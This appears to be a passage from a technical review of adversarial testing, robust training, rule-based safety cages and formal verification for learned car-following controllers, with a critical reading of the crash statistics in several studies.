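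With the penalty and a single fixed adversary, the follower crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 episodes against new adversaries, and in 55 of the 120 ordinary episodes. It had learned to handle one adversary but had lost much of its ability to follow other vehicles. This is surprising because the penalty was supposed to preserve its old behaviour. A likely reason is that the penalty applied only in the states that came up during tuning, and a single adversary repeating a single strategy covers few states. In other states, nothing kept the network close to its old actions. Mixing the original recordings into the tuning would probably help, but the group didn't try this.

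Training against one learning adversary fixed the follower's ordinary driving, but the follower still crashed more than it had before tuning, and new adversaries needed only 16 episodes to cause the first crash. Crashes fell below the original level only when several adversaries trained in parallel, each in its own copy of the simulation. With 25 adversaries, their average reward rose for the first 1,000 episodes and then settled at about 0.5 per decision, which corresponds to a steady two-second headway.

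The count went up again with 50 adversaries. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that the follower then had too little experience against each one to learn to counter it. Every version trained for 2,500 episodes in total, so going from 25 adversaries to 50 cut the episodes against each from 100 to 50. The explanation is reasonable, but the group seems to have tuned only one follower for each number of adversaries, so chance could account for part of the pattern.

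The reduction from 800 to 78, just over 90%, is probably a little optimistic. The group tried five different numbers of adversaries, and this is the best of the five results, measured on the same test used to choose it. Tuning a second follower against 25 adversaries and running a fresh test on it would give a fairer figure.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed, because no version combined many adversaries with no penalty. The 78 crashes per run are no better than the 63 of the plain mixture density network, which was trained without adversaries. But ARC does offer a way to repair an existing follower without changing how it drives in normal traffic. The version with 25 adversaries matched the original's minimum and mean headway to the hundredth of a second.

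Later work on attacks against a car's sensor data uses similar methods. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the adversary also learns, so that the driver doesn't overfit to fixed attacks. A constraint keeps the driver's actions under attack similar to its actions when there is no attack.

### Learning from crashes without the right answers

The 11,227 crashes in the Surrey comparison already provide examples of what not to do, but ordinary imitation learning can't use them because they don't include the correct pedal action.

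DAgger could supply the correct actions, but Kuutti and colleagues object that the demonstrator isn't always available to label large amounts of new data, and that people find it hard to name the right action when they aren't driving. Both objections are good ones for a human demonstrator but matter much less for a program like IPG Driver.

The group instead built an adversarial mixture density network, which needs no labels for the crashes. For each state, it outputs two normal distributions over pedal values. The safe one, with mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, learns from the two hours of IPG Driver recordings. The unsafe one, with μ_c and σ_c, learns from 275,000 state-action pairs taken from the crashing follower in the last second before each of some 11,000 collisions.

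A third term in the training loss pushes the two distributions apart in the crash states. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two normal distributions it is

D = log(σ_c/σₛ) + (σₛ² + (μₛ − μ_c)²)/(2σ_c²) − ½

Suppose the crashing follower typically pressed the gas to 0.3 in some state, and both standard deviations are 0.1. If the safe distribution also has a mean of 0.3, D is 0. If its mean is −0.3, which is moderate braking, D is 18. Training raises D, so it favors the braking distribution.

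But D is also 18 if the safe mean is 0.9, close to full gas, because the formula rewards any difference from the action that led to a crash, in either direction. The preference for braking presumably has to come from what the network has already learned from IPG Driver. In states where the network has learned to brake a bit more than the crashing follower did, the extra term strengthens that tendency, but where it has learned to apply more gas, the term could make things worse.

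D also has no upper limit, so a network could keep increasing it at the expense of good driving. The group used a learning rate of 10⁻⁹ for this term, 100,000 times smaller than the one for imitation.

| Version | Crashes per run with new adversaries | Episodes to first crash | Crashes in ten hours of ordinary traffic | Minimum headway in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation follower | 800 | 245 | 0 | 1.74 s |
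| Plain mixture density network | 63 | 684 | 1 | 0 s |
| Both distributions, but no term to separate them | 51 | 1,998 | 2 | 0 s |
| Full method, action drawn at random | 1 | 1,974 | 0 | 0.90 s |
| Full method, mean action | 0 | – | 0 | 1.13 s |

Most of the improvement on the original came before the crash data was used. Learning to predict the unsafe actions without using them made little difference. The separating term then removed the remaining 51 crashes per run and the collisions in ordinary traffic.

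The evidence for that last step is weaker than the zero crashes make it look. Without the separating term, the adversaries needed an average of 1,998 episodes to cause a first crash, so they had only about 500 left to exploit what they had found. With slightly different luck, they might have caused far more crashes, or none. The headway results are more convincing. During the adversarial test, the full method's minimum headway per episode stayed above one second and fell little as the adversaries trained, whereas the original's kept shrinking.

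The speed range also limits the result, because the adversaries could go no faster than 30 m/s. The reinforcement follower crashed only when the lead vehicle could reach 35 m/s. The new network may have a similar weakness, since the group didn't test it against a lead vehicle that fast.

In ordinary traffic, the repaired follower's smallest gap to the lead vehicle was 11.3 m, compared with 23.8 m for the original, although their mean headways were almost the same, at 1.95 and 1.99 seconds. The repaired follower also drove less smoothly. In the episode with its shortest headway, it twice braked just as the lead vehicle began to speed up, then accelerated hard to catch up. Kuutti and colleagues treat this as a comfort problem because it never became dangerous. The same behavior might be unsafe behind a hostile lead vehicle, since the original follower got into danger by accelerating hard to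 close gaps. Drawing the pedal value at random from the safe distribution, instead of using its mean, made the driving jerky throughout.

### Rules that force the car to brake

A safety cage checks the network's output without changing the network. The two cages in the Surrey group's papers set minimum braking, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), based on the headway h and the time to collision T.

| Headway h | Minimum braking | Time to collision T | Minimum braking |
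|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6 s | 0 | Above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1 − 0.5h | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5T |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − h | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2 − T |
| 0.5 s or less | 1 | 1.0 s or less | 1 |

The car applies the largest of the braking values from the headway cage, the time-to-collision cage and the network. The cages' rules, unlike the network, are simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods.

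In ordinary traffic, these rules were enough to bring the undersized imitation network's crashes down from six to none.

Hard braking by an adversary is a tougher case. In the earlier example, a follower accelerates towards a braking lead vehicle and then holds its speed. When its headway drops to 1.6 seconds, it is doing 31.3 m/s, and the lead vehicle is 50 m ahead at 14.8 m/s and slowing to 12 m/s. The headway cage then requires 20% braking, and more as the gap shrinks. If braking force is proportional to pedal input and full braking gives 10 m/s² on a dry road, the follower matches the lead vehicle's speed with about 10 m to spare.

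On the most slippery road in the test, it still hits the lead vehicle, with a speed difference of about 3 m/s. That is much better than the 19 m/s without a cage, but it is a crash. The reason is that on this road a follower at speed v, behind a lead vehicle at speed u, can avoid a collision only if the gap is larger than

(v − 12)²/(2 × 3.9) − (u − 12)²/(2 × 6)

which assumes that the lead vehicle brakes as hard as the limits allow and the follower does the same at once. In the example this comes to 47 m. The follower has 50 m when the cage first acts, so it has to brake fully almost immediately, and the cage begins with a fifth of that. A cage that compared the gap with this formula would act in time, at the price of braking earlier than necessary on dry roads.

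None of the group's papers reports an adversarial test with the cages switched on. The easiest repair to try would be to add them to the original imitation follower and train new adversaries against the combination, because the follower wouldn't need retraining.

Cages can also produce training data. Kuutti and colleagues retrained the undersized imitation network on the cages' corrections, and they liken this to DAgger with the cages in place of a human expert. Cages take little effort to use but give much less information than an expert. They label only the states in which they intervene, and each label is the minimum braking the cage allows, which may not be the best action.

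For reinforcement learning, Kuutti and colleagues kept the cages on while training one of their full-size DDPG followers. A follower might never learn to brake by itself if a cage always brakes for it, so they deducted 0.1 points each time a cage intervened. The caged follower was the first to reach the best reward. When trained without the penalty, it took longer but ended up about as good.

The group then removed the cages for all the tests. In ordinary traffic, the follower trained with cages kept a minimum headway of 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 seconds for the one trained without them. Both also kept a safe distance from new adversaries.

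That retest was smaller than the others, with three adversaries per speed range, and the paper plots the shortest headway in each episode rather than counting crashes. If three adversaries all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. One of the ranges, 17–40 m/s, includes the speeds at which the earlier reinforcement follower crashed, so the result is encouraging. But the full-size follower also passed without the cages, so the result can't show that they made it more robust. The cages clearly helped only the undersized network.

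### Training reinforcement-learned drivers against an adversary

Adding an adversary to reinforcement learning can easily backfire. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. Their adversary disturbed the car's own steering and acceleration, by up to 20% of their maximum values, rather than controlling another vehicle.

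When the adversary's reward was the negative of the driver's, training went wrong in three ways. Some drivers became too cautious. Others failed so often early on that they never recovered. The adversary also tended to apply the largest disturbance all the time, so the driver learned to handle only that. The Surrey group later found problems much like the first and third in car following, namely a 21-second headway and 2,490 crashes.

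Ma and colleagues gave the adversary extra reward for keeping its disturbances below the maximum, so that it used strong ones only when weaker ones no longer worked. They also tried fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of the other's past behaviour instead of its latest version. The driver trained with both methods never left the road, even against a new adversary trained to disturb it. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers were less safe and less efficient than one trained without an adversary.

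*Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) is the work closest to the Surrey test. Its controllers followed a lead vehicle in a single lane, and an adversarial search program set the lead vehicle's starting position, starting speed and accelerations. The program gave a run a lower score the closer it came to breaking the safety rules, which forbade collisions and driving backwards. It kept the lowest-scoring runs and sampled new ones near them. After every ten rounds of training, it supplied ten new sequences for the controller to practise on.

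The group trained a cruise controller and an emergency braking system in three ways, with ten training runs each. They tested them on 28,037 recorded drives from German motorways and the same number of random ones. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision.

| Training | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random | Emergency braking, recorded | Emergency braking, random |
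|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.24% | 0.33% | 4.59% | 6.05% |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | 0.17% | 0.26% | 2.70% | 3.59% |
| Search program as adversary | 0% | 0% | 0.015% | 0.025% |

Wang and colleagues explain that a learned adversary looks for situations in which the controller earns little reward, and these needn't be dangerous. The search program instead looks for crashes. Luck is also an unlikely explanation because each method was run ten times, a check that the Surrey papers lack.

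The scenarios were demanding because the lead vehicle could start as little as 9 m ahead when both cars were travelling at 30 m/s, a headway of 0.3 seconds. But they were also easier in one way, because the controller received the lead vehicle's acceleration as an input, which neither Surrey follower did.

However, the final test contained no adversary. The group left adversarial scenarios out, reasoning that a controller is bound to score badly in them. But it had started the follower far enough behind the lead vehicle in each drive for a quick controller to avoid a crash, so a poor score would have been informative. The zeros show only that the controllers handle normal and random driving better. Running the search program again against each finished controller would have shown whether it could still make them crash.

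Training can also alternate between the two sides. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) trains an adversary against a driver on a two-lane highway, then the driver against the adversary, and so on. Either side may overfit if it trains only against the other's latest version, so *CRASH* also keeps all earlier versions and draws opponents from that pool. This addresses the forgetting that Gleave and colleagues observed. The process cut the driver's collision rate by 26%. That gain is modest, but the adversary could start beside or behind the car, where braking is less useful.

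### What a passed retest leaves unproved

Gleave and colleagues point out that training an adversary gives only a lower bound on how badly a policy can do. A crash proves that the follower has a weakness, but if there is no crash, either the follower has no weakness within the limits or the search missed it.

The second possibility is plausible because the reinforcement-learned follower first crashed in the 17–35 m/s range only about 50 episodes before the test ended.

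A stronger retest would let the adversaries train until their results stop improving and would add a different kind of search, such as the one Wang and colleagues used, although no amount of searching can completely rule out a crash. It would also report the shortest headway in each run, to distinguish followers that always stay at least a second behind the lead vehicle from those that repeatedly stop half a metre short and may have avoided a crash by luck.

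### Proving that a follower can't crash

Reachability analysis replaces the search with a calculation of which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). For a car follower, the calculation starts with a range of gaps and speeds, finds every pedal value the network could give within that range, and then finds every gap and speed that could result a moment later. Repeating this step covers all possible drives at once. If none of the resulting sets of gaps and speeds contains a gap of zero, no crash is possible.

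The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the program uses larger, simpler ones that are certain to contain them. A proof based on the larger sets is still valid, but they may include a crash that could never happen, so a safe controller can fail the check. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, says that early methods often had large errors of this kind.

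In the most relevant recent work, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) check and repair reinforcement-learned cruise controllers. These controllers divide the possible states into small cells and apply one fixed action in each. When the analysis finds a possible crash, the program looks for a different action just before it. If none would help, it goes back another step. It also marks the states from which no action can prevent a crash.

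This suits the imitation follower because its mistake, continuing to accelerate, came seconds before the impact. Correcting only the last action would be too late to prevent the crash.

The program repaired all five of the group's cruise controllers and proved that they would never hit the lead vehicle, however long they drove. The proof covers starting gaps of up to 100 m and about 96% of the starting states from which a crash is avoidable. The repair took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the fact that a gap of zero is a crash. When the group also supplied the boundary beyond which a crash is unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the cells. Ordinary fine-tuning, repeated until the controller passed the check, changed 97% of the cells. The repaired controllers also earned more reward than before, 3,861 points on average against 2,434.

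Kresse and colleagues also tried fine-tuning without a proof, for another 200,000 steps. None of the resulting controllers was completely safe even in simulation, and some drove much worse than before.

The lead vehicle drives at a constant speed throughout, so the proof does not cover one that brakes, let alone a hostile one.

In principle, the same analysis could cover every adversary in the Surrey comparison. At each step, the program would allow any acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s² that keeps the lead vehicle within its speed limits, instead of a single speed. A follower that passed would be safe from every lead vehicle that obeys these acceleration and speed limits, including ones that no search has found. The sets would grow faster because the program would have to track the lead vehicle's speed as well as the gap and the follower's speed, and there would probably be more false alarms.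 But tracking three quantities is still a small problem, and the braking formula above already gives the boundary of the hopeless states on the most slippery road.

The imitation follower and its repaired versions are good candidates for the analysis because they have no memory. The reinforcement follower would be much harder to check because its 16 LSTM units carry 32 numbers from one decision to the next, and the analysis would have to track all of them as well as the two cars. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to systems with more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

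A proof would also apply only to the equations that describe the car. Such proofs normally use simple motion formulas, and CarMaker's vehicle model is far more detailed, so the analysis would need a margin for the difference. It would also need a margin for road friction, which neither follower can measure.
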